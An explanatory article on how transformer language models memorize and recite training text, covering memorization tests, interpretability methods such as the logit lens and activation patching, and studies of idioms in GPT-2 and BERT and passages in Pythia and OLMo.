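# How transformer language models recite memorized paragraphs

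## Verbatim recall and the tools for studying it inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, across a very large collection of documents. Most of what the trained model writes appears nowhere in that collection, but its output occasionally matches a passage of the training text token for token. Researchers call this verbatim recall, or recitation, and say that the model has memorized the passage. When the model runs, it has no access to the training documents. It has only the prompt and its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so any part of a long recited passage that does not come from the prompt must come from the weights.

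Much of the interest in recitation comes from concerns about privacy and copyright, because the recited text may be someone's address or novel. Studying the mechanism is a narrower task, which involves finding which words of a prompt trigger a recitation, which parts of the network produce it, and at what depth the correct next word becomes more likely than the alternatives. Researchers must first establish which passages a model recites, and the field has a conventional test for this.

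### The fifty-token test

The test splits 100 consecutive tokens of known training text in half. The model receives the first 50, the prefix, as a prompt. It then generates 50 more by greedy decoding, choosing the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output. The passage counts as memorized if all 50 generated tokens match its second half, the continuation.

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) applied this test to GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 125 million weights, using 13,450 passages from its public training set, the Pile. They scored each passage by its exact match (EM), the number of generated tokens that agree with the training text before the first mismatch. The model reached the full score of 50 on 442 passages. Another 12,422 passages scored 10 or less and served as the non-memorized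 comparison group. The remaining 586 scored between 11 and 49, meaning the model recited part of the passage before its first error.

One of the 442 is a newsletter sign-up box. The prefix runs from "headlines out of Washington never seem to slow" to "offers via email from", and includes an invitation to subscribe to The D.C. Brief and a request for an email address. GPT-Neo continues verbatim with "TIME", the publisher's name, followed by "You can unsubscribe at any time", the terms of use and a reCAPTCHA notice.

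Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, however small its lead. For the newsletter, Stoehr and colleagues report an average negative log-likelihood of 1.074, which they define over only the 50 recited tokens. That corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.074), or about 34%, per token. If the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it would produce the whole continuation less than once in 10²³ attempts. The newsletter still passes the test under greedy decoding because the correct token ranks first at all 50 positions.

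The test can also err in the other direction, by missing text the model has memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B reproduces exactly about one time in seven under random sampling. The passage fails the test because greedy decoding produces slightly different wording. Such differences are often trivial, such as a stray space after a dash. On 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, exact greedy matching gave a rate of 0.61%. Counting sampled outputs as well, and allowing up to five token edits, raised the rate to at least 2.57%. In experiments that rely on the greedy test, "non-memorized" therefore means only that the model did not recite the passage exactly under greedy decoding.

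### What a match leaves open

A model's output can match its training text even when the model hasn't memorized that text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives a simple example, in which a user types the first sentence of *Harry Potter* and asks a chatbot to repeat it, so the chatbot only has to copy the prompt. Common phrases are a subtler problem, because any competent model of English will complete them. Tests for memorization therefore require a minimum length of matching text. Each additional token is another chance for the output to differ, and by about 50 tokens (some 37 words) coincidence is generally no longer a plausible explanation.

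In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of matching tokens required affects measurements of recall. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages on which OLMo 2 32B had trained and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended, gave the model a 50-token prefix from each, and checked its greedy output. When they required 10 matching tokens, the model succeeded on 7.54% of the passages it had seen, against a false-positive rate of 1.84% calculated from the unseen ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent recall could therefore be explained without memorization. When they required 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the false-positive rate rested on a single passage, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

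A 50-token match is good evidence that the model stored something, but it doesn't show that the model stored all 50 tokens as one item. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that some sequences a model seems to have memorized from a single exposure are ones it could have completed anyway, such as templates and number series. The newsletter is probably a mixture of stored and predictable text. Many websites have near-identical sentences about unsubscribing and terms of use, but "TIME" following "from" is specific to this newsletter. Exact match counts every token equally, and an experiment that traces how the model produces "at any time" may be tracing ordinary language modeling.

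### How much current models recite

The amount memorized varies greatly from one text to another. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of sequences sampled from Books3, an unauthorized collection of nearly 200,000 books used in its training, but almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. The researchers obtained a near-perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* novel from a prompt of a few words. Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, with mixed results. In tests run in August and September 2025 and reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the same novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro,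 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so these percentages can't be used to rank the models, and most of their other attempts on copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. A 2026 paper on fine-tuned models, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, puts coverage of some books as high as 85–90%, but Cooper disputes that measure because it counts runs of as few as five words, the prompts contain detailed summaries of the passages sought, and the paper has no control using books published after the models' training. All the commercial models in these tests have since had successors, and the figures do not apply to those newer models.

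### One forward pass

Much of the research on how models recite memorized text uses far smaller models than these. Llama 3.1 70B has about 560 times as many weights as GPT-Neo 125M, and researchers can examine the smaller model's parts one by one. A forward pass is the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction of the next token. In the newsletter example, it takes the 50 tokens of the prefix and predicts "TIME".

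The model first looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers, for each token and adds another that encodes the token's position. Each position then keeps a vector of its own through all 12 layers. A layer does not replace this vector but adds to it, and the running total goes by the name of the residual stream. If x is the vector at one position, a layer computes

x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

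x″ = x′ + (output of the MLP block).

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. GPT-Neo 125M has 12 of them in each layer, and each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix turns the current position's vector into a query q. The key and value matrices turn the vector at every position up to and including the current one into a key k and a value v. The head takes the inner product q·k for each of these positions (many models also divide by a constant) and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1:

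weight of position j = e^(q·kⱼ) / (sum of e^(q·k) over all available positions).

Suppose the current token is "from", and the scores for three earlier tokens, "Brief", "the" and "via", are 4, 1 and 1. If those were the only positions, the weights would be 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by its output matrix, and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream. Because "Brief" has most of the weight, researchers say that the head attends to "Brief".

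The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function that damps some entries and lets others through, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Each layer has 50 weight matrices, four for each of its 12 heads and two for the MLP block, and the whole model has 600.

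After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by the same formula as above, dividing e raised to a token's logit by the sum of that quantity over the vocabulary. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, "TIME", appends it to the text and runs the computation again. A 50-token recitation therefore takes 50 predictions, and from the second onward the input includes the tokens already recited.

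The architecture narrows down the possibilities. The token "from" enters the model as the same vector in any text, apart from the position. Only attention heads move information between positions, so they must bring whatever distinguishes this sign-up box from others to the last position. But "TIME" does not occur in the prefix, so no head can copy it from there. Some weights have to turn "The D.C. Brief", or whatever else in the prefix matters, into the name of the publisher. These weights could be in the MLP blocks or in the heads' value and output matrices, and we need experiments to find out which.

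### Four ways of looking inside

The logit lens applies the model's final readout to the vector at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "TIME", "us" and "our", whose logits under the lens are 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5 after layer 5, and 8, 3 and 2 after layer 10. Softmax gives "TIME" a probability of 41% after layer 5 and 99% after layer 10. It ranks first both times, so a researcher who tracked only rank would date the outcome to layer 5, while one who tracked only probability would date it later. The lens shows how the prediction changes with depth, but not which head or block is responsible or whether later layers use the early lead. It may also miss a token that is present in a form the readout can't detect, since the readout was trained to fit only the last layer. This concern is greatest for the early layers.

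Gradient attribution scores components by how strongly a small change in them would change the loss. The loss L here is the average of −log p over the 50 tokens of the continuation, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The score that Stoehr and colleagues use is

score of a component = the largest |∂L/∂w| among its weights w.

One backward computation through the network gives this for all 600 components, so the method takes little compute. Its weakness is that it measures only the effect of small changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a component. Suppose a single weight w sets the lead of "TIME" over one rival at 2w logits, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−2w)) and the gradient of −log p is −2(1 − p). At w = 1, p is 88% and the gradient is −0.24. At w = 4, p is 99.97% and the gradient is −0.0007, about 350 times smaller. In both cases, setting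 w to zero would bring p down to 50%. A recitation can therefore depend entirely on a weight whose gradient is close to zero, because the model already gives the next token a probability near 1. A large gradient shows that the output is sensitive to a component, but not that the component stores the text.

Neither method changes the forward pass, and a component can be highly active during a recitation without contributing to it. The head in the example above puts 91% of its attention weight on "Brief". If the vector it then adds to the residual stream raises every logit by the same amount, softmax cancels the effect and "TIME" has the same probability as it would without the head. The head may also attend to unusual words in any text, recited or not. Comparison with non-memorized passages helps rule out this second possibility, but ruling out the first requires intervening in the forward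 pass and measuring how the output changes.

The crudest such change is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts, then run the model again.

effect of a component = EM of the intact model − EM with the component switched off

If ablating a component lowers the exact match from 50 to 12, the effect is 38. Ablating a component that the model needs for all text will also end the recitation, so this figure is hard to interpret without a control, such as the loss on ordinary text under the same ablation. Replacing a component's output with zeros can itself cause damage, because later layers may never have received such an input in training. Replacing it with its average is milder. A null result is also ambiguous. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of "TIME", and the closest rival's logit is 2. If either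 head is removed, "TIME" still leads by 3 to 2 and the output stays the same, but if both are removed, "TIME" loses. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Activation patching, or interchange intervention, replaces an internal value with the value that the same location had in a run on another text. Huang and colleagues write GetVal(M(x′), l) for the value that model M computes at location l when it reads text x′. The patched run is then

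M with l ← GetVal(M(x′), l), applied to x.

Here x might be the newsletter prefix and x′ a random text of the same length, with l the residual stream at the word "Brief" after layer 3. If replacing the value at l with the one from x′ stops the model from producing "TIME", the prediction depended on what that location held. Patching also works in reverse, by altering one word of the prefix so that the recitation fails and then patching in a value from the intact run. If the probability of "TIME" is 90% with the intact prefix, 10% with the altered one and 70% after the patch, then the patch has restored (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 75%, of the difference. The two directions can give different results, because a location may be necessary for predicting the word but not sufficient to restore it.

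Because the patched value comes from a real run, patching avoids the artificial zeros of ablation, and it can target one layer at one token. The result depends on the choice of x′, however. Patching doesn't reveal the effect of information that both texts share, such as the fact that each is a sign-up form, because the swap leaves that information unchanged. A patch to the residual stream also shows only that the information passes through a location, since the vector there is the sum of everything that earlier layers have added. Stoehr and colleagues tried patching in both directions alongside their gradients, and it identified different components than the gradients did. These results don't contradict each other, because the gradients measured the effect of tiny changes to weights used at every position, whereas the patches swapped whole activations at a single token.

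## Idioms in GPT-2 and BERT: the word is ranked first early and made probable late

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) used the logit lens to track how models recall a single word. They gave each model an English idiom without its last word, such as "there's no such thing as a free", and recorded the missing word's rank and probability after every layer. In all four models they tested, the word reached the top of the ranking while its probability was still small, and the probability then rose steeply. They concluded that the early layers store and retrieve memorized text and that the later layers add confidence. The measurements clearly show the rise in rank before probability, but they are weaker evidence about where the memory is stored.

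### Text that only memory can complete

The fifty-token test requires known training text, and it picks out different passages for every model. Haviv and colleagues wanted a fixed set of phrases on which a correct answer would itself be evidence of recall, whatever the model. They proposed two criteria:

- **Single completion.** Only one last word is correct, whatever text surrounds the phrase.
- **Irreducible prompt.** The word is the only correct one when the whole prompt is present. If someone removes or changes part of the prompt, other endings become possible.

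Most sentences can end in more than one way. "To get there fast, you can take this" can end in "route", "train" or "advice", and a model can produce any of these from a general knowledge of English. "It's raining cats and" has one usual ending, but a model that had never seen the phrase might guess "dogs" from "cats" alone, which makes the prompt reducible. Haviv and colleagues argue that if a phrase has a single completion and an irreducible prompt, a model that completes it correctly very probably recalled it. A wrong answer is less informative, because the model may have stored the idiom and failed to retrieve it.

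Idioms suit these criteria because their meaning doesn't follow from their words. Taken literally, "crying over spilt" could be followed by "water", "wine" or "juice", and only familiarity with the expression favours "milk". Neither "crying over" nor "over spilt" is enough on its own to predict "milk". The criteria hold only approximately ("think outside the" could be followed by "classroom"), but they hold far better for idioms than for ordinary sentences.

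The researchers collected idioms from three existing datasets and a website for learners of English, then discarded 55.7% of them. Most of those discarded (48.5% of the total) had fewer than four words, such as "break a leg", where the prompt "break a" could also end in "promise" or "window". Another 6.1% had endings that language models could guess from part of the prompt. The researchers gave four models fragments of one to four words and dropped an idiom, such as "go back to the drawing board", if at least three models produced its last word. Finally, they removed 1.6% because the last word was too similar to a word in the prompt, as in "boys will be boys". They measured similarity with word embeddings, vectors that place related words close together. The remaining 814 idioms, which include "make a mountain out of a molehill" and "think outside the box", average 4.7 words.

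### Reading the prediction after each layer

Haviv and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-2, which predicts the next token as GPT-Neo does, and two of BERT, an older kind of model that fills a gap using the text on both sides. For BERT, they put a gap marker and a full stop after the prompt. They counted an idiom as memorized by a model if the model's top prediction was the idiom's last word, or the first token of that word if it had several. Of the 814 idioms, GPT-2 medium had memorized 364, GPT-2 large 392, BERT base 230 and BERT large 305. The larger model of each pair had memorized more, but *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), a study of newer models in six languages, found that larger models don't necessarily memorize more idioms.

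There were two comparison groups for each model, the idioms it got wrong and random snippets of Wikipedia of similar length. In all three groups the researchers tracked whichever token the model finally predicted, right or wrong. Their reading of the layers is the logit lens:

p = softmax(E h)

Here h is the vector at the position of the prediction after a given layer, and E is the model's embedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 medium, h has 1,024 entries and E has about 50,000 rows. The rank of a token is the number of tokens with a higher probability, so the top token has rank 0. Because the researchers tracked the final prediction, its rank is 0 after the last layer in every group, and ranks can differ between groups only after earlier layers.

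One example is the prompt "there's no such thing as a free" in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the shape of the published curves.

| After layer | Rank of "lunch" | Probability of "lunch" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 0.00001 |
| 8 | 150 | 0.001 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.70 |

After layer 16 in this example, a probability of 6% is enough to make "lunch" the most probable token, because the other 94% is spread over some 50,000 alternatives. "Lunch" stays ranked first through the remaining eight layers as its probability changes.

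Haviv and colleagues call the fall in rank "candidate promotion" and the later rise in probability "confidence boosting". In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the average rank for memorized idioms fell until about layer 20, past the middle of the network, and the probability stayed below 0.1 up to that point. The probability then rose and ended above 0.6, as it did in all four models. For the idioms that the models got wrong and for the Wikipedia snippets, the final probability was only about 0.2, and the two phases were less pronounced or ran together.

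The memorized words also started lower in the ranking. After the first layer of GPT-2 medium, their average rank was about 6,000, against 3,000 for the comparison groups. In GPT-2 large, the averages were 3,000 and 1,500. Word rarity explains little of this difference, because a word's frequency correlated only weakly with its initial rank (between −0.22 and 0.15). Haviv and colleagues prefer the explanation that the first layers detect local patterns such as common word pairs, which help with ordinary text but not with an idiom, where the model has to combine information from the whole prompt.

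### How distinctive the two phases are

Individual idioms vary widely around these averages. When the researchers sorted GPT-2 medium's memorized idioms into seven clusters by their curves, 55% fell into a cluster where the word started near the top of the ranking. The other idioms, some of which began tens of thousands of places down, account for the average of 6,000. In every cluster, the word's probability rose late and ended above 0.5, but a long climb through the ranking is typical of fewer than half of the idioms.

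The late rise is also steep partly because of softmax. Suppose the logarithm of a token's odds, p/(1 − p), rises by 1 at every layer, and the token's probability ends at 70% after layer 24. Its probability is then 46% after layer 23, 4% after layer 20 and 0.08% after layer 16. The probability curve looks flat for most of the network and then rises steeply, even though every layer adds the same amount to the log-odds. If the log-odds rise at the same rate but the probability ends at 20%, it is 8% one layer before the end, and the curve never reaches its steep part. The contrast between memorized idioms and the comparison groups could therefore come from a difference in final probability, without any special process for recall. The published probabilities don't rule out a real change of behaviour in the middle layers, but a plot of log-odds would be a better test of it.

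Rank has a similar problem on a linear plot, where a fall from 6,000 to 3,000 takes up half of the vertical axis but is only a factor of two. On the logarithmic plots that Haviv and colleagues also made, the groups start much closer together and differ more in the upper layers.

To test how well the curves identify recall in individual cases, the researchers trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to tell a model's memorized idioms from its non-memorized ones. They gave it different kinds of information in turn and tested it on idioms it had not trained on. Half of these were memorized, so guessing would be right half of the time.

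| Information given to the classifier | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at every layer | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 77.6% |
| Probability at the last layer only | 79.5% | 83.3% | 77.7% | 74.2% |
| Rank at every layer | 63.2% | 59.5% | 73.3% | 64.5% |
| Token IDs only | 58.0% | 59.4% | 58.8% | 71.6% |

The headline accuracy of roughly 77–85% comes from the first row, and most of it from the last layer. In GPT-2 large, the probabilities at all the earlier layers add less than a percentage point. "Memorized" in this experiment means "completed correctly". High-probability predictions tend to be right more often, so the final probability would probably separate right answers from wrong ones on many tasks that don't involve memory. Rank, the measure of candidate promotion, did little better than token IDs in GPT-2 medium, no better in GPT-2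 large, and worse in BERT large. The two phases describe the average course of a memorized prediction fairly well, but they don't reliably identify one.

Other work suggests that the late phase is a general feature of these models. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the logit lens to ordinary text in GPT-2 and two other model families. They found that predictions moved little towards the final one in the first half of the network, then changed markedly from about the halfway point, where neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common. The late rise in probability also appeared in later tests on longer texts, including those in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), for both memorized and unmemorized text.

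The lens is also least reliable in the early layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) uses 204,800 tokens of text in GPT-2 small to compare the ordinary lens with a tuned lens, which first applies a correction learned separately for each layer. After the first of the 12 layers, the ordinary lens ranked the correct token first 3.0% of the time and the tuned lens 9.0%. After the seventh, the figures were 10.8% and 19.0%, and at the last layer they were equal. Haviv and colleagues used the ordinary lens, so a memorized word may have been recoverable from their models earlier than its rank suggests. For "Abraham", the continuation "Lincoln" ranked first after a single layer.

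### Switching off parts of the MLP blocks

To find out which layers do the work, Haviv and colleagues also intervened in the forward pass. They chose the MLP blocks, which earlier research had linked to stored knowledge. In the form they use, the output of a block is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(h) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … , where mⱼ = f(h · kⱼ)

Each neuron has a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The key determines, through the nonlinear function f, how strongly the neuron responds to the incoming vector h. The neuron then adds its value vector, multiplied by this response mⱼ, to the residual stream. The size of this contribution is |mⱼ| times the length of vⱼ, so a response of 3 and a value vector of length 2 give a contribution of size 6. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 such neurons in every layer. Earlier work interpreted the keys as detectors of textual patterns and the values as promoting groups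 of related words, such as past-tense verbs.

The experiment used 100 randomly chosen idioms that GPT-2 medium had memorized. For every run of up to three consecutive layers, the researchers zeroed either the 10 largest contributions in each layer or all the others, and counted how often the model's prediction changed. Zeroing all the others leaves only 10 of a block's 4,096 neurons, which nearly removes the block.

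When the researchers removed the smaller contributions, the share of changed predictions fell steeply across the first 10 layers and much more gently after that, and interventions in the upper layers rarely changed the prediction. The correct word's rank stayed at 0 on average after interventions in layers 11–24 but dropped more than 20 places after interventions in lower layers. Zeroing the smaller contributions in layers 2–4 lowered it by about 60 places. Disabling three upper layers reduced the word's probability by up to 33%. This fits the account in which the lower layers select the word and the upper ones raise its probability.

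The first layer was far more important than any other. Zeroing its smaller contributions changed the prediction for all 100 idioms. The correct word fell more than 6,000 places in the ranking, even when the researchers zeroed only the 10 largest contributions. Zeroing so few neurons had less effect in every other layer.

The experiment has no control, which weakens the evidence that recall depends on the early layers. Haviv and colleagues ran the intervention only on memorized idioms, and the additional analyses in their appendix use the same ones. If the same zeroing also changes predictions that need no recall, such as completing a phrase repeated in the prompt, the result may only show that early layers matter for any prediction.

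That is very likely the case for the first layer. Lad and colleagues removed whole layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, including GPT-2 medium, while the models processed a million tokens of ordinary text. Without the first layer, the predictions became close to useless, with probability spread thinly over many tokens. Most other deletions did much less harm, and the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy across deletions and swaps of neighbouring layers. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, got a similar result in GPT-2 medium by copying one layer's weights into another layer. He measured the change in the model's output by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same. It was 2.60 for the first and second layers, but only 0.036 for the fifth and sixth.

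This has a good explanation unrelated to memory. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP block seems to finish turning a token into a usable vector. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) subtracted the original token embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP block added its output. The average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The later layers evidently didn't need the original embedding, because the MLP's output had replaced it. Zeroing that output deprives the later layers of the words of the prompt, which ruins any prediction, memorized or not.

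The decline over layers 2–10 is harder to explain as general damage to the model, because removing a single layer in that range affects predictions on ordinary text relatively little. But Lad and colleagues removed one whole layer at a time, whereas Haviv and colleagues disabled most of the MLP neurons in up to three layers. Errors from an earlier change also have more layers in which to grow, so the effect would probably decline somewhat with depth on any text. Measuring how much of the effect is specific to recall would require the same intervention on other confident predictions.

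*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) reports, based on causal interventions, that early layers, especially their MLP blocks, retrieve an idiom's figurative meaning. The model in that task is given the complete idiom and doesn't need to supply a word, but the result still gives some independent support for the idea that early MLP blocks recognize familiar word sequences as units.

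### Facts and the late drop in probability

Haviv and colleagues repeated the lens experiment on statements of fact, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French". They took 17,855 of them from a dataset whose compilers had removed easily guessed answers. GPT-2 medium completed only 786 correctly, or 4.4%. For these, the answer's rank and probability followed the same two phases as for idioms, with the probability rising quickly from about layer 16, once the answer was ranked near the top. For the statements it got wrong, both measures changed gradually. The researchers regard facts as weaker test material than idioms because the same fact can appear in many wordings, so a model can answer correctly without recalling any particular text.

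For facts, unlike idioms, the average probability of the correct answer dropped from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. Haviv and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which allow more than one good continuation. They checked 100 prompts by hand and found that for 82 of them, the model's top five tokens included more than one correct continuation.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) offer another explanation in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They found that when GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models answer questions such as what a country's capital is, the prediction of the correct answer weakens in the last layers. They traced this to two processes in the final layer. Most attention heads there attend to the first position of the text and add frequent tokens such as "and" to the prediction, while the MLP block moves the residual stream towards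 a frequency-weighted average over the vocabulary. Both processes reduce the loss when a confident answer is wrong. When they counteracted these processes in GPT-2 small, the average probability of the correct capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

The idioms don't show this drop, as they should if the damping applied equally to every prediction. The two explanations may be compatible. Lv and colleagues found that the drop shrinks when the prompt includes a few solved examples, which make it clear that a capital city should follow. Without examples, the model tends towards safe continuations such as "not". The final layer may therefore reduce confidence mainly when the prompt leaves open what kind of continuation should follow, as factual sentences often do and idioms seldom do.

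Their results also make it less clear that early layers retrieve the answer. In GPT-2 small, the country's name becomes noticeable at the final position only in the tenth of 12 layers, where an attention head copies it from earlier in the prompt. The capital overtakes it one layer later, after the MLP block has acted. For this kind of fact, at least, the model does much of the work of producing the answer in its late layers. An early layer may prepare the words that later layers look up. Zeroing it would then abolish recall even if the answer were stored elsewhere.

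### One missing word is not a paragraph

For a typical idiom in the dataset, the model is given three or four words and must predict one more, while reciting a memorized paragraph takes 50 predictions in a row. The idiom experiments provide no evidence about how a model tracks its position in a passage of that length, or whether it uses the same components to continue a passage as to start one.

Studying idioms also fixes in advance some things that would be open questions for paragraphs. The irreducible-prompt criterion means that every word of an idiom's prompt should matter, so the trigger is the whole prompt, whereas in a 50-token prefix the trigger might be one unusual name. And because an idiom has only one completion, the probability of its last word can rise above 0.6 on average. The tokens of the newsletter that GPT-Neo recites are typically much less probable.

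Haviv and colleagues intervened only on MLP blocks, so their experiments don't identify the attention heads that must have brought "such thing" and "free" together before the model could predict "lunch". Stoehr and colleagues later studied whole paragraphs in GPT-Neo, examining both attention heads and MLP blocks, and found that the gradients were again larger in the lower layers.

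## The same layer pattern tested in later models and longer texts

Haviv and colleagues observed candidate promotion and confidence boosting in models supplying one missing word. If these phases are characteristic of recall, they should also appear when newer models recite longer passages, and be weaker or absent for text the models have not memorized. Bowen Chen, Namgi Han and Yusuke Miyao of the University of Tokyo compared memorized and unmemorized text in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, published in March 2026.

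### A late rise with or without memorization

Chen, Han and Miyao studied 20 models from six families with known training data: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, three generations of OLMo, and StarCoder, a family trained only on code. The models range from 160 million to 32 billion weights. For each model, they sampled 300,000 sequences from every domain of its training data, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. They then ran a shorter version of the fifty-token test, with a 32-token prefix and a 32-token continuation, and counted how many generated tokens matched the training text.

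memorization score = (number of positions where the tokens agree) / 32

A sequence counts as memorized if its score is 1 and unmemorized if its score is 0. The unmemorized group is stricter than the comparison groups in earlier experiments, because a single matching token anywhere in the continuation excludes a sequence from it.

The researchers then applied the logit lens and found that, for both groups, the probability rose gradually in the early layers and sharply in the later ones. They concluded that the late rise is mainly a general mechanism for producing output. Memorized tokens still had a large advantage in the later layers, often above 0.5, and became highly predictable well before the last layer.

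Some of that advantage follows from how the groups were chosen. The model's top-ranked token was right for all 32 tokens in one group and for none in the other, so the groups would differ in predictability even if recall involved no special process. The groups may also contain different types of text. About 74% of the sequences that Pythia 12B had memorized came from sources the researchers classed as structured, such as GitHub, and 8.6% came from free text. Code is often easy to predict without memorization. A better comparison group would be unseen text that the model continues with equal confidence.

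The idiom experiments separated the phases by rank, but Chen, Han and Miyao reported only probabilities, which can't show a rise in rank while the probability is still low. If a token has probability p, fewer than 1/p − 1 tokens can rank above it, because each of them has a probability greater than p and all the probabilities sum to 1. A token with a probability of 0.1% could therefore rank anywhere from first to 999th, and one with a probability of 2% anywhere from first to 49th. A token is certain to rank first only if its probability is above 50%. In the early layers, where the published curves are low, memorized tokens could be rising thousands of places while the others barely move, or both groups could be rising at the same rate.

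The 2026 results are therefore evidence against treating a late rise in probability as a sign of recall. They neither confirm nor contradict the finding that memorized words reach the top of the ranking in a distinctive way.

### Adding noise after the first layer

Chen, Han and Miyao also disturbed the models' internal computation. They added random noise to the residual stream after the first layer:

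h̃ = h + ε

Here h is the original vector, and the entries of ε are random numbers with mean 0 and a standard deviation of α times the typical size of an entry in h. The researchers used values of α from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.5, an entry of typical size 2 changes by about 1.

The researchers compared the outputs of the attention heads in the noisy and undisturbed runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In all the models, the similarity fell in the early layers and recovered in the later ones, but it recovered less for memorized sequences. The MLP blocks followed much the same pattern. The researchers interpreted this to mean that later layers remove part of the noise, and that recitation relies on more specific internal signals than ordinary text does. Based on these results and the logit-lens curves, they proposed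 a two-stage hypothesis in which early layers set up the features and connections needed for exact recall and later layers turn this information into output probabilities.

The experiment is weak evidence for the first half of that hypothesis. The researchers added noise only after the first layer, so the disturbance had to appear in the early layers first. To test whether recall depends more on early layers than late ones, they would need to add the same amount of noise at several depths and compare how much recall worsens.

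The recovery may also occur without later layers removing any noise. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 after the first layer, and the noise has length 5 and is at right angles to it. The cosine similarity with the undisturbed vector is 10/√125, or 0.89. If later layers add a vector of length 40 in the original direction, the similarity rises to 50/√2525, or 0.995, with all the noise still present. Attention heads take a rescaled version of the residual stream as input, so their outputs could recover for the same reason. The difference between memorized and unmemorized sequences is more informative, because the noise must affect the two groups differently to produce it, but it might again reflect the type of text.

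In the first-generation OLMo 7B, recitations of structured text survived noise much better than recitations of other text. Structured text made up 49.7% of memorized sequences without noise and 91.3% at the highest noise level. In OLMo 3 32B, its share barely changed, from 44.4% to 44.6%. An account of recall based on its sensitivity to noise would have to explain this difference between models.

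The researchers also disabled attention heads one at a time while the models recited memorized sequences, replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. Heads in the first layers were generally important. Disabling a head in the first layer changed about 15% of the generated tokens in the first-generation OLMo 1B model and about 5% in the 7B model. Beyond the first layers, importance declined with depth in Pythia, while OLMo 2 13B also had important heads in its middle and later layers. Like the idiom intervention, this test lacked a control, because it used only memorized sequences.

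### Where Pythia's weights change during memorization

Researchers can compare layers more directly by studying training. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (September 2026), Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues examined copies of Pythia models saved at different points in training. For each model, they used 64 memorized passages and 64 controls, and calculated layer by layer how training on a passage would change the loss on that same passage.

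In Pythia 1B, the memorized passages were most sensitive to weight changes in the lower layers. When the model trained on a passage, the weight changes in those layers were also the most closely aligned with the direction that would reduce the passage's loss, and this alignment was stronger in the MLP blocks than in the attention heads. For passages that occur more than five times in the training data, training on other text tended to undo this learning, mainly in layers 0–3. Alignment in the MLP blocks was only about half as strong for the controls, which is evidence that the lower layers hold weights specific to memorized passages. This doesn't establish what those weights do. They might encode the next word or help the model recognize the passage so that later layers can supply the word.

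Eichin and colleagues also switched off individual attention heads in the finished models. After they zeroed the weights of one head in the first layer of Pythia 1B, the model recited only six of the 64 memorized passages. The loss on control text rose by about 0.25, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of 1.28. The effect may be less selective than it looks, because the test requires 32 correct tokens in a row, and moderate damage at each token could account for most of the drop. If each token independently had a 93% chance of remaining correct, the model would recite only about 10% of the passages in full, or roughly six of the 64. In the same search, the researchers found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more, and they suggest that larger models have several copies of the mechanism.

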